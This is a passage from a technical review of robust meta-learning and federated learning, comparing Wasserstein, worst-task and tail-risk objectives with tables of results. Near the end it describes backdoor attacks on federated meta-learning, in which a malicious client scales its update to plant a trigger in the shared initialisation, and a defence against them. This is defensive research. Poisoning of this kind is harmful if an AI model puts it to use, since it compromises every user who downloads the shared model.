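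A penalty on large weights would make μ positive, but Lin and colleagues mention none. Even with one, the condition would be hard to meet. For logistic regression with ten classes and all weights at zero, the product H_θx H_xθ is already 0.9, so the theorem would require μ ≥ 9 for λ = 0.1, μ ≥ 0.9 for λ = 1 and μ ≥ 0.09 for λ = 10. The squared distance curves twice as strongly as the theorem assumes, and correcting for this halves all three figures. The corrected figure for λ = 0.1 is 4.5, still far above the weight penalties in common use.

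The assumptions of strong convexity and bounded gradients also conflict, because the gradient of a strongly convex function grows without limit as the parameters move away from the minimum. Restricting the parameters to a bounded region removes the conflict, and Lin and colleagues mention logistic regression over a bounded domain as an example.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so training may still succeed when they are violated. With logistic regression, the penalised maximum is finite for every positive λ, because the loss grows only linearly with the input while the penalty grows quadratically. The penalised maximum is also convex in the adapted parameters, since a maximum of convex functions is convex. The method may therefore work well at λ = 0.1, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

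### The MNIST experiment

Lin and colleagues divided a sample of MNIST among 100 clients and gave each client images of only two digits. They trained the initialisation on 80 clients and tested it on the other 20. Each test client adapted the initialisation using its clean support images, then classified clean images and images perturbed with FGSM. They compared ordinary federated meta-learning with Robust FedML at λ values of 0.1, 1 and 10.

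Lowering λ made the model slightly less accurate on clean images but much more accurate under attack. Setting λ to 0.1 gave the best protection, and its advantage over ordinary federated meta-learning grew with the size of the perturbation. There was no benefit at λ = 10. The results appear only as curves, so the gain is hard to compare with that of other defences.

Lin and colleagues attribute the failure at λ = 10 to an uncertainty set that is too small. This fits the linear example, where the exact shift is only 0.05. But the step-size problem could also explain the failure, because a search that overshoots would not find useful adversarial examples even if they existed. Rerunning the experiment with smaller steps would show which explanation is right.

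The shifts at λ = 0.1 could be large. For a slope of 1, the exact shift is a Euclidean distance of 5, equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average MNIST image has a Euclidean norm of only 9.2. The actual shifts depend on the trained weights, which the paper does not report.

FGSM was a poor test of ADML, but it is a fairly strong attack on the model here. In a linear classifier with two classes, the best direction to change each pixel stays the same as the image changes, so one full-sized step finds the worst perturbation within the pixel limit. With ten outputs this is no longer exact, but it should be close when the adapted model is mainly choosing between two digits.

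The convexity of the model is the more serious limitation. Logistic regression has no hidden layers to amplify small changes to the pixels, and this amplification is a large part of what makes deep networks vulnerable. Lin and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on the Twitter data, but only without the defence.

The test clients' tasks were also easier than usual few-shot tasks. With 80 clients holding two digits each, the training data almost certainly included all ten digits. At most, a new client had a new pairing of those digits, whereas the test tasks in miniImageNet consist of entirely new classes.

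The comparison also lacks a model trained on ordinary adversarial examples, such as a federated version of adversarial querying. Adding perturbed images to the query data would probably improve accuracy under FGSM whether or not the perturbations came from a Wasserstein objective. The experiment therefore shows that the whole procedure helps, but not that limiting perturbations across the distribution works better than limiting them for each image. *Learning while Respecting Privacy and Robustness to Distributional Uncertainties and Adversarial Data* (2020) uses a similar Wasserstein objective to train federated models without meta-learning.

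The support data stayed clean. The objective contains no maximum over Sᵢ, so it does not directly protect a client against poisoned images in its own support set.

### Wasserstein training of deep networks

The evidence on deep networks comes from ordinary image classifiers, without meta-learning or federated clients. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) compares a Wasserstein method called UDR with standard PGD training. UDR adjusts λ during training, raising it when the average shift exceeds the chosen radius and lowering it when the average shift is too small.

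A ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and its percentage accuracy was measured at the end of training. Attacks could change each pixel by at most 8/255, the usual limit.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.8 | 41.6 | 65.2 |
| Wasserstein (UDR) | 83.9 | 42.8 | 64.9 |
| Wasserstein with reweighting | 83.3 | 44.1 | 65.8 |

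The plain Wasserstein method gains 1.2 points against the stronger attack and loses 0.9 on clean images. It has no advantage at the smaller limit. On CIFAR-100, it and standard training both reach a best robust accuracy of 29.4% against ten-step PGD.

It also suffers from *robust overfitting*, where robust accuracy on test images falls as training continues. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy against PGD peaked at 53.2% and ended at 46.6%, while the accuracy of standard PGD training fell from 52.9% to 45.2%. Stopping at the peak therefore improved robust accuracy more than the choice between the two methods did.

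Liu and colleagues attribute the late fall in accuracy to sampling error. A Wasserstein ball around the training data covers small changes to the training images, but those images may also be unrepresentative of the images the model will be used on. Their remedy (last row of the table) perturbs the images and then lets the opponent put more weight on those with the highest loss. This reduced the fall on CIFAR-10 to 3.4 points. Sampling error should be a bigger problem in federated meta-learning, where each ball surrounds a few dozen examples instead of 50,000.

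Bai and colleagues instead used Wasserstein training as a short extra stage for networks that already resist pointwise attacks. They avoid λ by approximating the worst distribution for a small radius δ. Each image moves by δ times the size of its gradient, divided by the root mean square of the gradient sizes over the dataset. In a dataset of two images with gradients of size 1 and 3, the images move by 0.45δ and 1.34δ, and the root mean square of their movements is δ.

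This takes a lot of computation to calculate exactly, because the root mean square changes after every network update. Bai and colleagues estimate it from a random tenth of the training set. They also use an attack loss that ignores misclassified images.

They fine-tuned five networks for at most 20 epochs on CIFAR-10, with δ = 8/255. The next table gives percentage accuracy before and after fine-tuning. A pointwise attack limits the change to each image, and a distributional attack limits the root mean square change over all images.

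| Data used in pre-training | Clean | Pointwise attack | Distributional attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only, original TRADES network | 84.9 → 83.7 | 57.1 → 60.0 | 43.0 → 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 only, newer network | 86.5 → 85.4 | 60.1 → 62.1 | 43.8 → 53.4 |
| CIFAR-10 and extra photographs | 89.5 → 85.9 | 66.4 → 63.4 | 51.0 → 52.1 |
| 20 million synthetic images, network A | 92.2 → 88.9 | 70.9 → 68.7 | 53.2 → 58.0 |
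| 20 million synthetic images, network B | 92.4 → 91.5 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 52.1 → 55.9 |

Accuracy under the distributional attack rose by 1 to 10 points for every network, while clean accuracy fell by 1 to 3.5 points. Pointwise robustness improved for the two networks that had trained only on CIFAR-10 and fell for the three that had used more data. Bai and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on the small original dataset caused the drop in robustness.

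It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the Wasserstein objective. The paper compares each network only with the same network before retraining, so the extra epochs may have contributed too. The results also depended heavily on the settings. When Bai and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the original TRADES network, its accuracy under the distributional attack fell in all four configurations.

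### A stronger distributional attack

Bai and colleagues used 20-step attacks both to train and to test their networks. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, found that testing with this kind of attack can greatly overstate robustness. The accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network fell from 84.6% on clean images to 46.7% under this kind of attack, and to 25.2% under their own attack at the same radius.

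The older attack moves each image to a single new position. Le and colleagues instead look for the nearest misclassified version of each image and then decide how to allocate the perturbation budget. Suppose every image must change by 2ε before the model misclassifies it. A pointwise attacker, who can change each image by at most ε, causes no errors. A distributional attacker only has to keep the root mean square change within ε. Each error requires a squared change of 4ε², and the average squared change can be up to ε², so this attacker can make the model misclassify a quarter of the images. If the images lie at different distances from the decision boundary, the attacker starts with the closest.

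Much of the difference comes from allocating the budget better. When Le and colleagues kept the older search method but ran it at two strengths and then divided the budget optimally, accuracy on the same network was 31.4%. Their new search method lowered it by a further six points. The values in the last column of the previous table would probably fall too under such an attack, and the differences between the networks might change.

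Le and colleagues also prove that a Wasserstein objective can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one when it uses *cross-entropy*, the standard training loss for classifiers and the one in Robust FedML. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For example, in a two-class task where no allowed perturbation changes either model's output, model A might always give the correct label a probability of 51%. It then makes no errors and has a loss of 0.67. Model B might give the correct label 49% on nine inputs out of ten and almost 100% on the tenth. It is wrong on 90% of inputs, but its average loss is lower, at 0.64.

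Such extreme cases come from a construction in a proof, and ordinary training with cross-entropy has the same weakness. Milder disagreements occur in practice. Le and colleagues compared one trained CIFAR-10 network with eight others, and one of the eight was more accurate under the distributional attack but had a higher worst-case cross-entropy. A developer who picks λ or a stopping point by the robust loss could therefore choose the less robust model, and would do better to measure accuracy under attack directly.

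## Training for the worst tasks instead of the average task

Wasserstein objectives in federated meta-learning prepare each client for changes to its own inputs. Another family of robust objectives changes each task's weight in meta-training without changing the examples. MAML minimises the average loss over tasks, so it can produce an initialisation that adapts well to most tasks but badly to a few.

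### Giving more weight to the hardest task

Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, introduced TR-MAML, which solves

min over θ of max over p of Σᵢ pᵢFᵢ(θ).

Here Fᵢ(θ) is the query loss on task i after one adaptation step, and the weights pᵢ are non-negative and sum to 1. The objective amounts to minimising the loss on the hardest task.

"Task" has a broader meaning here than in earlier sections. Collins and colleagues call a single few-shot problem, with its own support and query sets, a task *instance*, and Fᵢ averages the loss over many instances. In their character-recognition experiment, a task is a whole alphabet and an instance is a handful of characters from it. The objective therefore protects against a hard alphabet but not against an unlucky choice of support images within one.

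Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Pick a batch of tasks at random, each with equal probability, and one instance of each.
2. Adapt the model to each instance and compute the query loss.
3. Update θ to reduce these losses, multiplying each by the current weight of its task.
4. Increase the weight of each task in the batch in proportion to its loss, then shift the weights back to the nearest set that is non-negative and sums to 1.

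Suppose three tasks start with weights of 1/3 and have losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. If all three are in the batch and the step size for the weights is 0.3, the weights first rise to 0.39, 0.42 and 0.63. These add up to 1.45, so the correction subtracts 0.15 from each, leaving 0.24, 0.27 and 0.48. The third task keeps gaining weight as long as its loss stays above the average.

Step 4 reuses losses that the model has already computed, so it adds very little work. Collins and colleagues found no significant difference in run time between TR-MAML and MAML.

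### What the theorems assume

The first convergence theorem requires every Fᵢ to be convex, with bounded losses and gradients. The distance from the best worst-case solution then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many steps.

A convex loss does not guarantee a convex Fᵢ, because adaptation can change the loss's shape. Collins and colleagues give the example of the loss 1/w for positive w. One gradient step of size α moves w to w + α/w², and the loss after adaptation is w²/(w³ + α). The adapted loss rises from zero to a peak and then falls, so it is not convex.

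A second theorem does not assume convexity, but it requires smooth losses and its guarantee is weaker. Training reaches a point where the weighted loss is nearly flat in θ and the weights are nearly the worst possible for that θ, but the loss on the worst task could still be high. Halving the tolerances on both conditions takes about 32 times as many gradient evaluations. The experiments depart from the theorem's assumptions, since their networks use ReLU activations, which are not smooth, and they update θ with the Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient steps.

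The generalisation theorem covers only new tasks that are mixtures of the training tasks. Such a task might draw half its instances from one training alphabet and half from another. Its expected loss is the same mixture of the training tasks' losses, so it cannot exceed the highest of them by more than an allowance for the limited number of training instances. A new alphabet is not a mixture of old ones, so the theorem does not cover the test tasks that matter most in few-shot learning.

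### Sine waves and alphabets

The first experiment uses the sine-wave problem that Finn and colleagues introduced with MAML. Collins and colleagues divided amplitudes from 0.1 to 5 into 490 bands and treated each band as a task. They trained on 95 easy bands with amplitudes up to 1.05 and five hard ones above 4.95. They then tested on all 490 bands, about 80% of which lay between the two training ranges.

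With five points per wave, TR-MAML reduced the mean squared error on the worst task from 3.89 to 2.82, while the average error rose from 1.02 to 1.09. With ten points, the worst-task error fell from 2.57 to 1.68 and the average rose from 0.66 to 0.77. These figures come from three runs, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two methods overlap, though only slightly for the worst task.

The second experiment uses Omniglot, with 25 alphabets for training and 20 new ones for testing. All the characters in an instance come from the same alphabet, which makes them harder to tell apart. The next table gives percentage accuracy. The "sampled" average weights each training alphabet by how often MAML draws it, and the "equal" average gives all alphabets the same weight.

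| Problem | Method | Training: sampled average | Equal average | Worst | New: average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-way 1-shot | MAML | 98.4 | 96.6 | 82.4 | 93.5 | 82.5 |
| | TR-MAML | 97.4 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 93.1 | 85.3 |
| 10-way 5-shot | MAML | 99.1 | 95.0 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 82.9 |
| | TR-MAML | 98.5 | 98.6 | 96.2 | 93.8 | 87.7 |
| 20-way 1-shot | MAML | 99.2 | 76.5 | 33.9 | 67.6 | 49.7 |
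| | TR-MAML | 92.2 | 90.0 | 82.4 | 74.3 | 58.4 |
| 20-way 5-shot | MAML | 99.7 | 86.4 | 50.3 | 80.0 | 67.9 |
| | TR-MAML | 98.5 | 98.0 | 94.6 | 87.6 | 78.2 |

TR-MAML gains between 3 and 10 percentage points on the worst new alphabet. Its average on new alphabets rises in three of these four problems but falls from 85.9% to 83.6% in the 10-way 1-shot problem.

Whether TR-MAML lowers accuracy on the training alphabets depends on which average one uses. In the 20-way 1-shot problem, it loses seven points on the sampled average but gains 13.5 on the equal average.

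The gap between these averages is large because MAML samples each alphabet in proportion to the number of different problems it can supply. An alphabet of 40 characters supplies about 42 times as many 5-way problems as an alphabet of 20. For 20-way problems the ratio is about 138 billion to one, so MAML would almost never sample the smaller alphabet.

TR-MAML both samples alphabets equally and adjusts their weights, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two changes. MAML with equal sampling would be a useful baseline. I suspect it would recover a good part of the gain in the 20-way problems, where ordinary MAML had hardly trained on the small alphabets.

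### The average over the worst fraction of tasks

A worst-task objective depends entirely on one task, which may be rare or impossible to learn. In 2023 work on tail risk, Wang and colleagues proposed DR-MAML, which minimises the average loss over the worst fraction 1 − α of tasks. Here α is a probability level, not a step size, so α = 0.8 selects the worst 20% of tasks.

Suppose there are ten tasks. Eight have a loss of 0.1, one has 0.5 and one has 2.0. The mean loss is 0.33 and the highest is 2.0. The worst 20% are the last two tasks, which average 1.25.

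To compute this average without sorting all the tasks, one can minimise

ξ + E[(loss − ξ)₊]/(1 − α)

over a threshold ξ, where (loss − ξ)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds ξ, or zero if it doesn't. With ξ = 0.5, only the last task exceeds the threshold, by 1.5. The expectation is 0.15, and the formula gives 0.5 + 0.15/0.2 = 1.25. A threshold of 0 gives 1.65 and a threshold of 1 gives 1.5, both too high. Any threshold between 0.1 and 0.5 gives the minimum, 1.25.

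DR-MAML also minimises the same expression over θ, using the query loss after adaptation. Setting α = 0 gives the ordinary average, and the expression approaches the worst-task objective as α approaches 1.

Easy tasks don't affect the objective until their losses reach the threshold. In the example, the losses of all eight easy tasks could rise from 0.1 to 0.4 without changing the tail risk, although the mean would rise from 0.33 to 0.57.

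In practice, training alternates between two stages. In the first, the model adapts to every task in a batch, and the query losses provide an estimate of the threshold ξ. The second stage updates the initialisation using only the tasks whose query losses exceed this estimate. With 16 tasks in a batch and α = 0.5, the update uses the eight hardest.

The table compares the three methods on new tasks. The first two rows give mean squared error, where lower is better, and the others give percentage accuracy. In the miniImageNet experiment, a "task" is a fixed group of classes, and the test has only four such groups.

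| Experiment | MAML: average | Worst | TR-MAML: average | Worst | DR-MAML: average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves, 5 points (error) | 1.02 | 3.89 | 1.09 | 2.82 | 0.89 | 2.91 |
| Sine waves, 10 points (error) | 0.66 | 2.57 | 0.77 | 1.68 | 0.54 | 1.70 |
| Omniglot, 5-way 1-shot | 93.5 | 82.5 | 93.1 | 85.3 | 93.7 | 84.1 |
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | 67.6 | 49.7 | 74.3 | 58.4 | 74.6 | 51.0 |
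| miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | 46.6 | 44.7 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |

DR-MAML has the best average in every row. On sine waves it is also nearly as good as TR-MAML on the worst task. Collins and colleagues reported a worst five-point error of 2.82 for TR-MAML. The DR-MAML paper gives this figure as 2.28, which would put TR-MAML clearly ahead, but two digits were probably swapped, since the other figures in that row match the original.

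DR-MAML's weakest result is on 20-way Omniglot problems, where its accuracy on the worst alphabet is only 1.3 points higher than MAML's. Its tail accuracy there is 66.4%, below TR-MAML's 68.5%, even though DR-MAML trains directly for that measure.

DR-MAML had an advantage in this comparison because it had more tasks to choose from at each update. It drew 50 sine waves in the five-point experiment and 16 Omniglot problems, then discarded the easier ones. The average and worst-case figures for MAML and TR-MAML on sine waves and Omniglot appear to come from Collins and colleagues, who used batches of 25 waves or eight Omniglot problems.

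Wang and colleagues attribute the better average result partly to the difference between the training and test tasks. This is plausible for sine waves, because nearly all the training waves were small and most of the test waves were larger. Extra practice on hard training tasks would therefore have helped with the average test task too.

They also tried the method from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, which keeps every task but gives more weight to those with higher losses. On five-point sine waves, it gave an average error of 0.91 and a worst-task error of 3.57, compared with 0.89 and 2.91 for two-stage selection. On the miniImageNet test tasks, the two methods differed by half a point or less.

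### Estimating the threshold from a small batch

The threshold should separate the hardest tasks from all others, but the algorithm estimates it from one batch. In the miniImageNet experiment, a batch held four tasks and α was 0.5, so DR-MAML updates on the two hardest tasks in each batch and discards the other two, even if all four are easy or all four are hard. If half of all tasks lie above the true threshold, it wrongly keeps or discards an average of 0.75 tasks per batch of four, or 19%. With batches of 16, the share falls to 10%.

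Accuracy on miniImageNet dropped sharply once α exceeded 0.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the threshold estimates were poor and that updates based on few tasks are unstable. Rounding may also explain the drop, because their example code rounds the number of selected tasks down, which would leave only one of the four for the update as soon as α passed 0.5.

They prove that the two-stage procedure reaches at least a local optimum if the threshold estimate is accurate enough and the losses vary continuously. They acknowledge that this theory doesn't apply to few-shot image classification, where the results can take only a limited number of values.

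Lv, Wang and colleagues proposed a better estimate of the threshold in *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (2024). Their version, DR-MAML+, replaces each loss in the batch with a small bell curve, adds up the curves and reads the threshold off the smooth result. On sine waves, this estimate was closer to the true threshold than the original one.

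The gains in accuracy were small. On the miniImageNet test tasks, average accuracy rose from 49.4% to 49.9%, tail accuracy from 47.5% to 48.1% and worst-task accuracy from 47.1% to 47.2%. Lv and colleagues suggest that the batches were too small for the smoother estimate to help much.

In their theory, training is a game in which one player chooses the tasks and the other then chooses θ. This reverses the usual order in DRO, where the learner commits first, and the order can change the learner's loss. Suppose θ has only two possible settings. Setting A has a loss of 0 on task 1 and 1 on task 2, and setting B has the opposite losses. If the learner commits first, the opponent can always choose the task with a loss of 1. If the opponent commits first, its best choice is an even mix of the two tasks, and the learner's loss is 0.5.

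Lv and colleagues prove that their game has an equilibrium, but computing it is NP-hard in general. Their convergence result applies near a solution and assumes that the choice of tasks changes smoothly with θ.

They also derive an upper bound on the tail risk over all tasks from the losses in a sample. One term in this bound equals α/(1 − α) times the largest possible loss, and it does not shrink as the sample grows. At α = 0.5 this term alone equals the largest possible loss, and at α = 0.7 it is more than twice as large. The bound therefore gives no information at either of the values used in the experiments, because no average loss can exceed the largest possible loss.

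### An adversary that generates tasks

TR-MAML and DR-MAML can only emphasise tasks that the sampler draws. *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2024) introduces AR-MAML, which trains a second network to propose difficult tasks. AR-MAML requires each task to have a *task identifier*, a short list of numbers that defines it. For a sine wave, the identifier is its amplitude and phase.

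The adversary is a *normalising flow*, a network that transforms one probability distribution into another through a series of reversible steps. It takes identifiers from the original distribution p₀ and shifts them towards tasks on which the adapted model has a high loss. With P for the adversary's distribution, the objective is

min over θ of max over P of E_P[L(φ, Q)], subject to KL(p₀ ‖ P) ≤ δ.

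KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P has moved from p₀. In this direction it becomes infinite if P gives no probability to tasks that p₀ includes, which discourages the adversary from dropping whole regions. During training, a penalty with strength λ replaces the hard limit.

Each round first updates the initialisation on tasks drawn from the adversary's distribution. The adversary then raises the probability of tasks with above-average losses and lowers the probability of those with below-average losses. The adversary doesn't need the gradient of the loss with respect to the identifiers.

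On sine waves, the adversary favoured large amplitudes, between 3 and 5, and phases between 0 and 1. For a pendulum whose mass and length vary, it avoided heavy, long pendulums and light, short ones, whose motion was apparently easier to predict. These patterns give a developer some idea of where adaptation fails, more directly than a list of high losses does.

The next table gives mean squared errors on three problems. The Acrobot is a linked pair of pendulums, and the model has to predict how each system will move. The tail columns give the average error over the worst half of tasks. The "shifted" rows use tasks from the trained adversary.

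| Test tasks | Average: MAML | DR-MAML | AR-MAML | Tail: MAML | DR-MAML | AR-MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves, original | 0.499 | 0.479 | 0.459 | 0.858 | 0.793 | 0.782 |
| Sine waves, shifted | 0.508 | 0.499 | 0.405 | 0.883 | 0.836 | 0.671 |
| Acrobot, original | 0.244 | 0.222 | 0.219 | 0.336 | 0.303 | 0.298 |
| Acrobot, shifted | 0.243 | 0.235 | 0.230 | 0.341 | 0.325 | 0.306 |
| Pendulum, original | 0.648 | 0.634 | 0.627 | 0.799 | 0.744 | 0.733 |
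| Pendulum, shifted | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.660 | 0.845 | 0.808 | 0.778 |

When the original identifiers followed a uniform distribution, AR-MAML had the lowest error throughout, but its lead over DR-MAML on the original tasks was small. When they followed a normal distribution, DR-MAML was slightly better on the original pendulum tasks, with an average error of 0.574 against 0.586 for AR-MAML.

The shifted sine waves are an easier test than they sound. They raise MAML's average error by less than 2%, and AR-MAML does better on them than on the original tasks. AR-MAML's own adversary produced this distribution, so AR-MAML had trained on similar tasks and the other methods had not. A distribution that none of the methods had seen in training would give a fairer comparison.

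The limit on the shift was essential. When Wang and colleagues removed it by setting λ to zero, the adversary concentrated on a narrow diagonal band of sine waves, and the model trained against it did very badly on the original tasks.

The need for identifiers is a more serious restriction for the image classifiers discussed so far. Two numbers describe a sine wave completely, but a choice of five kinds of animal has no such description. Wang and colleagues say their method may not apply to few-shot classification.

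### Predicting which tasks will be hard

DR-MAML has to adapt the model to tasks that it then discards. To update on B tasks, it must evaluate B/(1 − α), which is twice as many at α = 0.5 and ten times as many at α = 0.9. It skips the meta-gradient calculation for the discarded tasks, so the run time grows by a smaller factor.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation*, avoid most of this cost with a method called MPTS. A small network learns to predict a task's loss from its identifier and the losses recorded earlier in training. MPTS draws a large pool of candidate tasks, predicts their losses and chooses the tasks with the highest scores, where

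score = γ₀ × predicted loss + γ₁ × uncertainty of the prediction.

The second term favours tasks for which the small network's predictions are uncertain. The model adapts only to the chosen tasks, and their actual losses are then used to improve the small network.

MPTS uses its loss predictions only to rank tasks, so they don't have to be exact. On sine waves, the correlation between predicted and actual losses stayed between 0.4 and 0.8 and declined during training. Selecting tasks by their actual losses raised the run time by about 50% over MAML, while MPTS raised it by 14%.

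Wang and colleagues also tested MPTS on 5-way 1-shot image classification, using prompt tuning of CLIP instead of MAML. CLIP's text encoder can roughly describe each task, which partly solves the problem of missing identifiers. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over their six datasets. Resource use is relative to ordinary training and was measured on one of the datasets.

| Training | Worst 10% of tasks | All tasks | Run time | Memory |
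|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 80.2 | 91.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tail risk, actual losses | 81.0 | 92.0 | 1.33 | 1.61 |
| Higher weights for hard groups | 80.3 | 91.7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MPTS | 81.7 | 92.4 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

MPTS improves both averages with almost no extra time, but the gains are only 1.5 and 1.0 points. The gain on the worst tenth ranged from 0.5 to 2.3 points across the datasets. Tail-risk selection based on actual losses takes a third more time and performs slightly worse. Although MPTS only approximates that selection, its bonus for uncertain tasks also makes it explore more widely.

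A larger pool does not always help. On sine waves, average error fell at first as the pool grew, but rose again when the pool was eight times the size of the batch. The selected tasks then came from too small a region. The selection method in *Fast and Robust* (2025) might reduce this problem. It samples from the predicted losses and then searches for a diverse set of tasks, instead of taking those with the highest scores.

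### When the average gets worse

In the image experiments, tail-risk training usually improved average performance as well. Results were less favourable in reinforcement learning, where the model controls a robot or vehicle and learns from rewards.

In the 2023 study of DR-MAML, a simulated robot had to reach a new target after a little practice. The average reward per step was −16.6 for MAML, −15.3 for DR-MAML and −36.8 for TR-MAML, where values closer to zero are better. TR-MAML also did worst on the hardest target, with −81.3 compared with −46.9 for MAML, even though it was meant to improve worst-case performance. Wang and colleagues attribute this to worst-case optimisation being unstable when rewards vary widely between tasks.

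The MPTS experiments include simulated walking and running robots. Tail-risk selection based on actual losses lowered the average return in three of these environments, while MPTS matched ordinary training in two of the three. On the hardest tenth of tasks, MPTS beat ordinary training by more than 20% in every environment.

The risk of training for the worst tasks was clearer with a simulated lunar lander. The tasks differed in the strength of the main engine, and a lander with a very weak engine may be unable to land safely. Tail-risk selection and higher weights for hard groups both lowered the average return and had the lowest returns on the hardest tenth of tasks. Wang and colleagues explain that these methods devote too much training to tasks the model cannot solve. A high loss alone does not show whether more practice on a task would help.

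### Hard tasks and perturbed examples

These experiments test protection against hard tasks, or against a different mix of tasks from the one in training. None of the studies of TR-MAML, DR-MAML, AR-MAML or MPTS reports an attack that perturbs support or query examples. One of the MPTS datasets, ImageNet-A, consists of photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, but these are natural images with unaltered pixels.

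*Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation* comes closest to a direct test. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the outputs in each sine wave's support set. The noise greatly increased the errors of AR-MAML and DR-MAML on the original tasks, although both remained more accurate than the other methods. On the shifted tasks, AR-MAML lost somewhat less accuracy than the others.

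The sine-wave test is weak evidence about support attacks. It altered the outputs, whereas MetaAttacker altered the inputs and did severe damage within a pixel limit at which random noise was almost harmless.

Worst-task training is unlikely to protect much against query attacks, since even the most accurate undefended models that Goldblum and colleagues tested on miniImageNet failed completely under attack. Its effect on support attacks is less clear. The Omniglot results suggested that well-separated classes are harder to attack. If so, worst-task training might help by improving separation on difficult tasks, but nobody has tested this.

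A developer could also add attacked support sets to the training tasks, so that a tail-risk objective would select those that cause the highest losses. In the closest experiment, Agarwal and colleagues trained on the most harmful unaltered support images and found almost no gain on new classes.

Selecting tasks by their losses can backfire if someone has tampered with the training data. Tasks with corrupted labels tend to have high losses, so these objectives may give them more weight. This is a particular concern when the tasks come from federated clients.

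## Malicious clients and objectives for the worst client

Federated clients help to learn the initialisation, so a malicious client can plant a backdoor that every later user downloads. Honest training or adaptation to a new task on clean examples might remove it. Chen, Golubchik and Paolieri (2020) tested both possibilities in *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning*.

### A backdoor in the shared initialisation

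The motivating case is face recognition, where users train an initialisation together and each then adapts it to recognise their own friends and relatives. An attacker collects photographs of an impostor and labels them as one user's friend. The attack can succeed only if that friend is among the classes in the victim's task.

In the experiments, four users ran Reptile, a first-order relative of MAML that moves the initialisation towards the average of the parameters adapted to several tasks. The three honest users first trained the model to good accuracy, and the attacker then took part in a single round. The attacker trained on correctly labelled images and on images from other classes to which it had added a mark and the target class's label. On miniImageNet, the attacker aimed to have the model classify a marked yawl (a small sailing boat) as an arctic fox.

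The server combined three updates per round, and the attacker multiplied its own by three. If θ is the current initialisation, θₐ the attacker's version and the server weights the updates equally, the result is

θ + ⅓ · 3(θₐ − θ) + ⅓ · (the two honest updates) = θₐ + ⅓ · (the two honest updates).

The honest updates are small by this stage, so the attacker practically replaces the initialisation with its own. The table gives the percentage of marked images classified as the target after adaptation to five-way tasks. The attacker had not trained on these images. The rows differ in whether honest users had correctly labelled images of the classes that the attacker mislabelled.

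| Correctly labelled images | Omniglot: after attack | After 50 honest rounds | miniImageNet: after attack | After 100 honest rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 50 | 55 | 48 |
| In meta-training | 83 | 50 | 50 | 42 |
| In meta-training and adaptation | 75 | 40 | 32 | 25 |

Random guessing would give 20% in the first two rows. Honest training weakened the backdoor on Omniglot but had little effect on miniImageNet. Adapting for 500 steps instead of 50 was no more effective, lowering the success rate by less than ten points. This is probably because the adaptation images never contain the mark, so their gradients do little to change the model's response to it.

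On Omniglot the attack was also hard to notice, because accuracy on new tasks stayed above 98%. On miniImageNet accuracy fell from about 60% to 50%, a drop that honest users might well have noticed.

Assuming that one in four users is malicious is generous to the attacker. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, point out that studies of poisoning often let the attacker control 10% to 25% of clients, which could mean more than ten million users of a popular phone keyboard. A lone attacker could still scale up its update, but in a round of 100 clients it would have to multiply it by about 100. A server could reject an update that large if it sees individual updates, but some systems encrypt them so that the server sees only their sum.

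### Removing the backdoor on the user's side

For that reason Chen and colleagues designed a defence that each user runs alone. The user first mixes the downloaded parameters with random ones,

θ′ = 0.3θ + 0.7θ_random,

and then replaces the output layer with a *matching network*, which classifies a query by comparing its features with those of the support images. Finally the user trains the comparison and the features on clean examples.

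The backdoor's success rate fell to about 20% when the user had no correctly labelled images of the mislabelled classes. When the user did have them, it fell to almost zero on Omniglot and to 10% on miniImageNet. Accuracy on new Omniglot tasks stayed above 96%, but on miniImageNet it was only about 35%. Xu and colleagues measured 23% to 28% for a similar network that adapted from entirely random parameters, so the defence seems to remove much of the benefit of meta-training.

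The random parameters also account for much of the defence's effect. With the same mixing but an ordinary output layer, the attack's success rate on miniImageNet fell to 30%, compared with 20% for the matching network, and on Omniglot the two worked about equally well. When the user kept 60% of the downloaded parameters instead of 30%, the backdoor survived on Omniglot. A user who doesn't know whether an attack took place has to accept the drawbacks of this defence every time.

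### Minimising the loss on the worst mixture of clients

Clients can also do harm by being ignored. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, imagine a system that learns mostly from expensive phones, 70% of whose users are technical, and is then deployed on cheaper phones where only 5% are. Weighting clients by the size of their datasets gives a model for the wrong population. They propose to solve

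min over θ of max over λ of Σₖ λₖLₖ(θ),

where Lₖ is the loss on client k's data and the weights λₖ are non-negative and sum to 1. This is the TR-MAML objective with clients in the place of tasks and no adaptation step. As with tasks, a low loss on the worst client guarantees one at least as low on every mixture.

The server updates the client weights the way TR-MAML updates its task weights. To save computation, it can sample one of p clients at random and multiply that client's loss by p. This estimate is right on average, but its variance can grow with p².

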